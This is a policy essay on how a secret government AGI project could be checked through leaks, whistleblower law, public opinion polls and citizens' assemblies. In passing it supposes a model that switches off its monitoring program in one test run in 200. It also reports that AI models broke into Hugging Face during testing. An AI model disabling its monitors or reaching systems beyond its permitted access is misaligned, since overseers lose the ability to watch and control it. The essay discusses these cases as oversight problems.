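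The constant monitoring and separate teams that Aschenbrenner wants for an AGI project would mostly stop leaks by lower-level staff. An engineer who knew only her own part of the work could hardly document an abuse that involved several teams. Senior officials would still see everything and could still plant favourable stories. Pozen's theory implies that people would eventually stop believing those stories once other leaks stopped, so a government has some reason not to stop every leak. But with the model weights at stake, it would probably choose tight security over keeping its planted stories believable.

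The Manhattan Project came close to having a leaker of this kind. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, lay awake in 1945 wondering whether to tell a newspaper that the government was about to use an atomic bomb. He kept silent. In 1971, just after the New York Times began printing the Pentagon Papers, he wrote to the newspaper that he would have been right to speak.

### The Pentagon Papers

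In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of how the United States had got into the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the roughly 7,000-page study, copied it in 1969 and first took it to members of Congress, including Senator William Fulbright, who would not publish it. The New York Times began publishing it in June 1971. Readers learned that four administrations had misled them about the war. For example, the government had been running secret raids on North Vietnam before the August 1964 clash in the Gulf of Tonkin, which President Johnson presented as unprovoked when he asked Congress for authority to fight.

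The Nixon administration told the courts that further publication of the Pentagon Papers would do grave harm. The Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. But Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, had held back four volumes on peace negotiations, so Griswold's remark doesn't prove that the whole study was harmless.

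The leak had more effect on the law than on the war. *Outlawing Leaks* describes the resulting balance, in which the government could try to prevent leaks but could not stop newspapers from printing leaked material. When the study leaked, most Americans already told pollsters that the war was a mistake, and the last combat troops did not leave until 1973. Prosecutors charged Ellsberg with crimes that carried up to 115 years in prison. The judge would not let him tell the jury why he had copied the study, and dismissed the case only because of government misconduct, including a burglary of his psychiatrist's office by men working for the White House.

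### Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large archive of secret documents in 2013. The first story, on 5 June, revealed a court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The order relied on the secret reading of the Patriot Act that Senator Wyden had hinted at in 2011. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden had asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper had answered, "No, sir," and added, "not wittingly."

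In January 2014 a federal privacy board concluded that the bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis. The board could not find a terrorism investigation in which the records had made a concrete difference. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it a month later. The new law also required the government to publish the surveillance court's important rulings, or at least summaries of them. This made some of the rules of surveillance public while keeping its targets secret, much as Thompson's second-order publicity requires.

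The harm from Snowden's leaks is harder to judge. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that he had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done tremendous damage. Some damage is likely, because he also exposed ordinary spying on foreign governments. But the committee kept most of its evidence classified, and people still dispute how many documents he passed on. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 but says he took no documents there.

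The table compares the two cases using Sagar's conditions.

| Condition | Ellsberg | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals an abuse | Yes, if misleading voters about a war counts | Yes for the phone records, doubtful for spying abroad |
| Clear evidence | Yes, the government's own history | Yes, court orders and internal documents |
| No disproportionate danger | Probably; officials never showed serious harm | Disputed, with most of the evidence classified |
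| As limited as possible | Partly; he held back the volumes on negotiations | No, though he asked journalists to choose what to publish |
| Made openly | Yes, and he stood trial | Yes, within days, but from abroad |

Ellsberg meets the conditions better than Snowden, although Snowden's leak did more to change policy. Both leaks came late. Most of the Americans who died in Vietnam were already dead when the Pentagon Papers were published in June 1971, and the NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk for 12 years when Snowden revealed it in 2013. If an AGI project's first leak took that long, it would probably come too late to affect the project.

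### The lawful channels

A 1998 law gives intelligence employees a legal way to report abuses. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to her agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can approach the committees herself, but she first has to tell the inspector general and follow the agency's directions for contacting the committees securely.

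The law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer could use this channel to report that managers had falsified a safety test, but probably not to argue that they were knowingly taking too big a risk. The agency can also block a complaint. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers said the law didn't cover it. Congress received it after news of the dispute got out. Trump fired the inspector general the following year.

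The intelligence bill for 2027 would require inspectors general to give security guidance to a whistleblower within seven days of hearing that she wants to contact the congressional intelligence committees. It would also require agencies to tell the committees when they ask the Justice Department to prosecute an employee. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, Wyden welcomed the first change because directors could no longer block complaints by withholding guidance. But he noted that some whistleblowers don't want the directors to see their complaints. The committee voted nine to eight against his amendment to add protections from earlier bills.

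Agencies may not lawfully revoke a whistleblower's clearance to punish her for a protected complaint. If one does, she generally has to appeal within the executive branch, because courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions. Even if her complaint goes smoothly, it ends with a congressional committee whose members may be no freer to act on it than Senator Rockefeller was, and she has no lawful way to reveal a classified abuse to the public.

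### Would new AI whistleblower laws cover a secret project?

The AI whistleblowers who came forward in 2026 worked for companies, not on classified government projects. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February with public warnings. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. That account comes from press reports cited in a 29 October letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats, which *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises.

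The letter was mainly about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with an outside safety researcher used disappearing messages. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, takes the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and points out that Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The public can't yet tell who is right. If the three had worked on a classified project, prosecutors might have been examining those chats.

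Current law does little to protect private employees who warn about dangerous AI. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but private employees generally have to report particular kinds of wrongdoing to be protected, and a dangerous model may break no law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). California protects warnings about AI only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments to the California law also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

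The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report substantial and specific dangers from AI to a regulator, any member of Congress or a supervisor. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the Act in October. Supporters of AI safety rules don't always make whistleblower protection a priority. In September, 20 organisations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), but did not include whistleblower protection among their minimum demands.

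The Act would help little on a secret project. It protects only "lawful" acts and never mentions classified information, so an engineer who gave secrets to a reporter would be unprotected. It also doesn't specify whether she could show them to any member of Congress or only to those entitled to see them. It defines an employer as someone engaged in commerce, which fits a contractor but perhaps not a federal agency. If the government revoked her clearance, the contractor could say it had fired her because she could no longer do the job.

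A separate bill, which the Senate passed on 21 May, comes closer to solving that last problem. According to the U.S. Senate's *Record* (2026) for that day, it would protect contractors' staff when a federal employee orders the retaliation. For an AGI project, Congress could go further and list matters that staff may always take straight to a cleared committee, such as a falsified test or a secret change to whom the model obeys. A panel outside the project could restore clearances that managers had withdrawn in retaliation.

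### Can a check that breaks the law make a project legitimate?

If the director of a secret AGI project told voters to trust it because any serious abuse would leak, she would be relying on her staff to commit a crime for which she was threatening to jail them. She would also be treating silence as a sign of good conduct, even though staff would be just as silent if they were afraid or knew only their own part of the project.

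A leak can show that officials acted without the public's authority and give the public a chance to grant or refuse it, but a leak can't supply that authority. After 2013, court rulings and an open vote in Congress gave surveillance a better claim to legitimacy. Snowden made them possible, but he had no authority to decide the matter for anyone. Even if, as Pozen argues, the government has tolerated leaks for so long that they are part of how the system works, voters have never approved this arrangement. Officials also decide which leakers to prosecute, so they can weaken this check on themselves when it matters most.

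A legislature can make some leaks lawful. Canada's secrecy law lets certain officials who reveal secrets argue in court that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm, though they normally have to try internal channels first. Congress could create a narrower defence for AGI staff who expose a breach of the project's published rules, which would not cover revealing model weights or technical methods. Some people would wrongly think they qualified, and a court could not undo their disclosures, but elected legislators would have chosen to accept that risk.

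### When AI does the work of potential leakers

A project can also prevent leaks by employing fewer people. In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency would cut about 90 percent of its system administrators, who did the sort of job Snowden had held, and automate their work. An AGI project could go much further. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the tests and summarised the results, the project would need little cooperation from its staff. A few dozen people might know what it was doing, and the director could choose all of them. AI could also read every message they sent.

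The engineers could train the model to report abuses, an option Kokotajlo asked about. A model that could contact newspapers would be a serious security risk, because a foreign spy might feed it forged evidence of a coup. Training the model to refuse certain orders and alert an inspector general would be safer. But whoever controlled its training could remove that behaviour, perhaps without anyone noticing.

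Congress could instead require a minimum number of people from several agencies to read the raw test results and the record of changes to the model's instructions. The project's director should not be able to hire or fire them, and each should be able to contact the oversight committee directly. This would slow the project and increase the number of people who might betray it to China, but someone would still be able to object.

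## What the public says about government control and secrecy

Both a whistleblower in a secret AGI project and the officials she defied would claim to act for the public. Polls can partly test both claims, but they measure perceived legitimacy, not whether a government has the right to decide. Much of the evidence is also indirect, because pollsters have asked far more about regulating AI companies than about a government-run project.

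### Who should control or own it

RAND has asked the survey question closest to the one a national project raises. In March and April 2025, its researchers asked 2,000 US adults who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between governments and companies, and partnerships between several countries, came next, ahead of private firms or the US government acting alone.

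The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrusting everyone on the list. Not all the votes for public-private partnerships count against a national project, because Aschenbrenner's joint venture between the government and the AI companies would be one. However, people may not have pictured a partnership that worked in secret.

Public ownership of AI companies is popular when it means owning shares. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69 percent among those who read that "a Senator" had proposed the bill and 64 percent among those who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, a gap that could be due to chance. Even when Sanders was named, 48 percent of Republicans supported the bill. But a fund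 that owned half the shares would not necessarily decide what the companies train or whose instructions their models follow.

Pollsters have asked less about full public ownership. A September 2026 poll of only Democratic voters found that far more supported than opposed "public ownership and operation" of AI, according to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026). The person who commissioned the poll advocates public ownership.

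People are warier of government control when the question is about companies in general. In August 2025, just after the government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, only 23 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company (Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025)). But a survey of 600 people, reported that same week by The Washington Times (2025), found clear support for the administration's actions. The pollster described those actions as efforts to "level the playing field with China", which sounds more attractive than taking over a company.

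Taking control by force is less popular than buying shares. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 US adults from February 2026, during a dispute over whether Anthropic could restrict military uses of its models. In the poll, 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply and 35 percent supported it. Only 29 percent thought companies must give the military full access to their technology. ITIF is a think tank with technology companies among its funders, but the poll is still some evidence against Ackerman's plan to confiscate the companies under the Defense Production Act, which is one such emergency law.

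### Government or companies

Whether people trust the government more than the companies depends heavily on the question asked. Besides Verasight, three pollsters asked about this in 2026. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies but wants independent experts to have a larger role, published its survey in *AI Governance*. It covered 2,036 people between 29 January and 4 February, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports the third survey, from June.

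| Pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Who should generally have the final say in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
| AI Policy Institute | Whether government or companies should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
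| Fathom | Which groups people trust on AI | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| Fox News | Which is the greater threat to the country's future | Big Tech 52%, big government 47% |

Fathom found more trust in tech companies than in federal agencies. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other polls, because Fathom let people say they trusted several groups, whereas Verasight made them choose. Someone can trust engineers to understand a model and still want officials to be able to overrule them. The Fox News result reflects a recent shift. In 2019, 58 percent of voters saw big government as the greater threat and 35 percent chose the tech companies.

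Verasight asked about "the model" six days after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and was presumably referring to that dispute. More than half of the respondents said they didn't know enough to answer. The dispute was public and involved products people could use, so respondents would presumably know even less about a secret project's decisions.

People who prefer the government to a company may still doubt that it will do the job well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported in June that this doubt was common across age groups and education levels, though Republicans were divided. A particular president would also oversee any AGI project. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 67 percent of US adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few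 thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found in October that people most trusted experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But people agree less on which institution should oversee AI safety. In an August survey of 1,000 adults for Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 18 percent wanted a coalition of AI companies to monitor it, 13 percent wanted an international board of industry experts, and 20 percent weren't sure.

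### Slowing down, and what happens when China comes up

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said it was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. Just Capital found that 72 percent supported pausing or slowing development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

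These answers are a problem for anyone who wants to race to AGI, but they may not reflect views on a government project. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A voter could oppose this because she wants nobody to build it, or because she would rather the government did.

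Support for slowing down also weakens when it requires a concession. Fathom found that 83 percent of people supported slowing AGI development until the risks were better understood. When it asked them to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own AI, 49 percent chose coordination and 41 percent chose US control. Choosing coordination means giving up full US control, so the drop reflects more than a change in wording. It suggests that many of the 83 percent had not been thinking about what other countries would do.

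The alternative a poll offers matters just as much. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. Support was 63 percent when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for a secret government project would probably also be very different if the alternative were regulated companies rather than unregulated ones.

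Surveys give a less clear picture of how much people worry about China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. But when AP-NORC asked about several goals separately, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In Verasight's survey, 46 percent were very concerned about AI that humans could no longer control, and 25 percent were very concerned about falling behind China.

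People who worry about China are more open to a government project. RAND researchers estimated that someone whose concern was 10 out of 10 had nearly twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" as an otherwise similar person whose concern was 5. The same worry raised support for private firms almost as much, so it makes people want Americans in charge, but not necessarily the government.

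### Secrecy

None of these surveys asked whether the government may keep an AGI project secret, or whether it should publish its rules for reviewing AI models. In the closest question, from Verasight, 89 percent supported making AI companies publicly disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. That question was about companies rather than the government, mentioned no risk from publication and apparently had no "not sure" option. Support would probably have been lower if people had first heard that a test result might help hackers.

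In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans also supported keeping AI from America's adversaries. Many people must therefore want both the technology protected and the test results published. A project could satisfy them by keeping its model weights secret and reporting how its models behaved, but not by classifying everything.

Polls about government secrecy in general are only indirect evidence of how the public would view a secret AGI project. In a late 2018 Pew survey of more than 10,000 US adults, 69 percent said the federal government intentionally withheld important information that it could safely release. This matches what officials say about overclassification, though few respondents would have seen a classified document. The result suggests that many Americans would not accept without evidence that an AGI project's secrets were necessary.

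The public does not reject all secrecy, however. In June 2013, days after the first Snowden stories, Pew and USA Today asked 1,512 adults about the leak. Respondents split almost evenly on whether it served the public interest (49 percent) or harmed it (44 percent), but 54 percent wanted the government to prosecute the leaker. This is close to Sagar's view that the public can benefit from a leak that should remain a crime. Neither poll mentioned AI, and a war or a serious AI accident could change people's answers.

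### Outside the United States

An American AGI would also affect people in other countries, many of whom don't trust the United States to regulate AI. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Americans were split, with 44 percent trusting their own country and 47 percent not. The question was about regulation, so the results may overstate how many foreigners would trust the US government to own the most powerful system.

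People may know little about a government programme even when it is not secret. In a February 2026 survey reported by the Safe AI Campaign (2026), which wants stricter rules, only 9 percent of Australians had heard of their government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. After reading some basic information, most thought the initiatives could be effective. A government could announce an AGI project and publish its rules with hardly anyone knowing about them, so openness alone would not give the project the public's informed approval.

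### What each position can claim

Those who think security requires secrecy can point out that most Americans value leadership in AI and want to keep the technology from adversaries. But most people also think AI is already moving too fast, so advocates of secrecy can't claim that the public wants a race. Nor can they claim that the public has accepted a secret government project. Support for government authority over AI companies doesn't show such acceptance, because someone can want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model without agreeing to let them build one.

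Supporters of public deliberation can cite a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future. But the alternative was billionaires in Silicon Valley, and a new group led by the AI safety advocate Alex Bores commissioned the poll (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). AI also ranked last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, so people who want a say may not want to spend much time on it. The ease with which people's answers change is better evidence for deliberation, because it suggests that many Americans do not have settled opinions about AGI yet, as Manin would expect with a new question. For the same reason, nobody can use these polls to predict what the public would decide after deliberating.

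The poll results fit the argument for secrecy under public rules fairly well, because people want some things guarded and others published. But none of these pollsters described such rules and asked whether they would make the secrecy acceptable. The 89 percent who want companies' test results disclosed may want more openness than second-order publicity requires.

Independent experts have the most support, which helps the fourth position. But people have in mind experts outside the government who check on private companies, while an AGI board would be a federal body checking on a federal project. People might see the board as a group of independent experts, whom 71 percent trust in Fathom's survey, or as another federal agency, which only 51 percent trust.

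## Can citizens' assemblies deliberate without the classified details?

Poll answers about AI change with the wording of the question, so it makes sense to ask people again after they have had time to learn and argue. A mini-public does this with a small group of citizens chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) recounts how one in Ireland recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The Irish members could study the whole question, but members of an assembly on a secret AGI project could do so only if the government told them its secrets.

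### How a mini-public works

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly on AI that met over two weekends in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people who received letters, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 of these by lot, adjusting each volunteer's chances so the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

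The members first heard from experts and two politicians from different parties. They sorted their concerns into eight groups, cut these to five, and spent the last day writing and voting on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and an independent body to audit AI providers. Facilitators tried to give everyone a chance to speak. In a closing survey, members rated the facilitators' neutrality at 10.1 out of 11.

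A lottery can't select an exact cross-section of the public, because people can refuse to take part. Those who placed themselves furthest to the right made up 11.2 percent of the people who answered the questionnaire but only 6.8 percent of the volunteers. The adjusted draw raised their share to 8.1 percent. About nine in ten of the people invited never replied, and nobody knows how their views differed.

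Supporters think a mini-public can stand in for a debate that a whole country has no time to hold. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl imagined a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study one issue for perhaps a year. He thought they would decide what the public would decide if it had the best available knowledge. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), researchers have found that mini-publics deliberate well, can overcome polarisation, and are hard for elites to manipulate by framing an issue.

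### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that the rest of the public would have to defer blindly to an assembly. Its members resemble the public when they arrive, but deliberation is supposed to change their minds, so they may no longer resemble it when they vote. The Swiss members finished with a more favourable view of AI than they started with, and a voter who still distrusts AI could fairly ask why their change of mind should bind her.

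Telling a citizen outside the assembly that people like her took part doesn't help much. The members disagreed, and she can't tell whether those who share her values won or lost the vote. If she must accept the result whether or not its reasons persuade her, she is no longer governing herself. Lafont would still hold assemblies, but to start or improve public debate, for example by showing that informed citizens reject a policy most people take for granted.

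This objection does not apply to the Irish assembly, because voters could read its recommendation, hear both sides campaign and decide for themselves. An assembly that had seen an AGI project's secrets could not explain its reasons, so voters could judge only the result.

### How much power AI assemblies have had

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels" for measuring how much power an authority has handed over. The table applies their definitions to an AGI project.

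| Level | Who decides | Example for an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials alone | The project writes its own rules for using a model |
| 1 | Officials, after asking citizens for advice | An assembly suggests rules and the project adopts the ones it likes |
| 2 | Citizens, unless officials amend or veto the decision by a procedure fixed in advance | The assembly's rules apply unless the president vetoes them under that procedure |
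| 3 | Citizens, with no veto | The assembly's rules bind the project |
| 4 | Citizens, whenever a set condition is met | Every plan to use a more powerful model triggers a binding decision |
| 5 | Citizens, who also control when and how such decisions take place | Citizens' bodies choose which of the project's steps need their approval |

The AI exercises held so far have all been at about level 1. California published the results of the latest in October 2026. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that more than 2,700 residents took part through surveys and live discussions. They signed themselves up, so this was not a true mini-public. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says that the most popular themes included making AI companies answer for harm, and that one participant wanted to force the companies to "open up their black box".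 An executive order, quoted in the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*, requires state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", so the departments decide how much to use.

Snohomish County in Washington State did use a lottery. In spring 2026, residents spent three weekends working out how their county government should use AI. The group had 29 members according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), and 40 according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80 percent support. Another, which would have stopped the county from replacing whole departments with AI, failed with 79 percent. The county council formally recognised their work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*).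 Council members had said they would consider turning the recommendations into law.

Even in this open process, members lacked inside information. Several wanted to question the county staff who used the AI systems, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Facilitators also kept returning the discussion to what the county controlled. A few members who cared more about data centres and the environment wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, which the facilitators agreed to print as an appendix. A secret project would have more to hide and stronger reasons to keep the agenda narrow.

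The Swiss assembly had less formal power than the one in Snohomish, because no public authority had promised to consider its proposals. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's council of ministers, brought together 60 people chosen by lot to discuss European AI policy. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's main AI law the previous December, so the panel could advise only on what came next.

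AI companies have run larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained a research model on the results, and Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The political theorist Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the research model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which she says a small team wrote without asking the public.

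Meta's forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 each drew more than 1,000 people from several countries, but Meta kept the power to decide. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

These exercises show that ordinary people can agree on sensible rules for AI. They don't show how an authority would respond if citizens told it to stop, because the citizens didn't have that power. The sponsor also chose when to consult them. A permanent assembly would partly solve this, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends one for Britain. East Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, which chooses the topics for its assemblies without waiting for politicians to ask.

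### The Cambridge review board

Lay people have judged risky science before. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed eight residents to a review board. They included a heating-oil dealer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a doctor and a structural engineer, but nobody who did the research.

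For about four months the board questioned scientists for and against the experiments, and it staged a mock trial in which each side could cross-examine the other. In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made their main recommendations law a month later. The board was formally only level 1 because the council could have ignored it, so a body's formal level can understate its influence.

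The board is good evidence that people without technical training can decide carefully about a technical risk. It is weaker evidence for a mini-public, because the city manager picked the members. It is weaker still for a secret project, because the members could call critics from Harvard's own faculty, who were free to contradict their colleagues in public. A classified project could offer only experts it had cleared, and many of them would depend on it for their jobs.

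### One question for three designs

Suppose the project wants to use a new model to repair software across the government's networks, and an assembly has to decide when the project may use such a system. Three important facts are classified. The model can find serious flaws in widely used software within hours, and as easily in foreign systems as in American ones. It switched off the program monitoring it in one of every 200 test runs. American spies believe China's best model is four months behind.

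Ovadya and colleagues suggest testing whether members have the critical information and whether outsiders can understand and check the decision. These tests conflict when the information is classified, because the more of it members know, the harder it is for them to explain their decision to outsiders.

#### Deliberating only on values and rules

In the first design, the members never see the classified details. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding in advance what risks a society will accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. Xiyue considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical accident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve dangerous information. An assembly could also consider whether to pursue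 AGI at all, which is the question Lazar and Pascal want democracies to answer first.

A hundred citizens might agree on three rules. The project may use a model for defence but not attack. Outside testers must first confirm that the model can't escape its monitors. If they find a problem, the project must wait six months while engineers fix it. Anyone could read these rules and argue with them, so voters would not have to defer blindly.

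The secret facts would complicate two of the rules. When the government searches American software for flaws to repair, it also gets a list of ways into foreign computers running the same software, and the first rule doesn't settle whether the government may keep that list. The six-month wait looks prudent if China is two years behind, but the United States could lose its lead if China is four months behind. Members who knew China was that close might choose a shorter wait, or decide that safety was worth losing the lead.

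They could prepare for some of this by writing conditional rules, such as one letting Congress shorten the wait if a rival was less than six months behind. But they can't write conditions for abilities they haven't imagined, and officials would be judging in secret whether a condition applied. The assembly would therefore also need to say who decides when its rules don't fit.

#### Using a certified summary

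In the second design, the members read an unclassified summary, and an independent person who has seen the whole file certifies that it is fair. Similarly, under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, judges in American criminal courts can let prosecutors replace secret evidence with a summary if the defendant keeps "substantially the same ability to make his defense". The certifier could check whether the assembly can decide substantially as well from the summary as from the full file.

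The summary of the file might say that the model is very good at finding software flaws, that in rare cases it did not cooperate fully with monitoring, and that a foreign rival is not far behind. All of this would be true, and an assembly might reasonably approve the model on condition that the project monitored it more closely.

But "rare" means one run in 200. If the model behaved as it had in the tests and the project ran it 10,000 times a day, it would switch off its monitor about 50 times a day. Closer monitoring wouldn't help if the model could switch that off too. Members who knew either the rate or what the model had done might well refuse. A competent certifier would insist on including both, since China couldn't learn how to build the model from either, although they might encourage a saboteur.

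Much therefore depends on who appoints the certifier. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative citizens, who would spend three months learning about AI before choosing among constitutions for AI models. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would probably help vet the council's learning materials. It has the expertise, but an official certifier could come under political pressure, as CAISI reportedly did when officials told it to pause its public reports.

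Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, see a similar weakness in the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let in. If the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the evaluators' reports can't reassure a rival. An AGI project's certifier should likewise be independent of the project. The leaders of both parties could jointly appoint one for a fixed term, and the project could be barred from using the model until the certifier approves the summary.

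#### Showing citizens the secrets

The third design lets randomly chosen citizens see the secrets, as American courts already do with jurors. The security rules the Chief Justice issued under the 1980 Act don't require jurors to have clearances or background checks, and jurors may see any classified evidence the judge admits. After the verdict, the government can ask the judge to warn them not to reveal it. In some trials, jurors and witnesses look at a secret document while everyone refers to its contents in code, such as "Country A", so that the public gallery doesn't learn what it says.

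Jurors can even see more than the accused. In 2005, a jury convicted Ahmed Omar Abu Ali of conspiring with al-Qaeda after seeing full versions of classified documents that he had seen only in redacted form. An appeals court held in 2008 that this had violated his right to confront the evidence against him, but it upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong.

Most jurors see few secrets, however, because the judge and lawyers settle before the trial which ones the case needs. Jurors also decide what somebody did, whereas an AGI panel would have to decide what risk a country should take. The most useful part of the court system to copy is the judge's power to dismiss the charges if the government won't disclose a secret that the judge finds the defence needs. A law on AGI could force a similar choice on the project, between showing the panel its file and not using the model.

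The project would probably want to vet the panel's members, since a foreign spy would have more reason to approach them than to approach a typical juror. But background checks look at debts, drug use and foreign relatives, so they would exclude some groups more than others. The government could reduce the need for vetting by keeping members' names secret, letting them read the file only in a secure room, and leaving out the model weights and training methods, which they wouldn't need.

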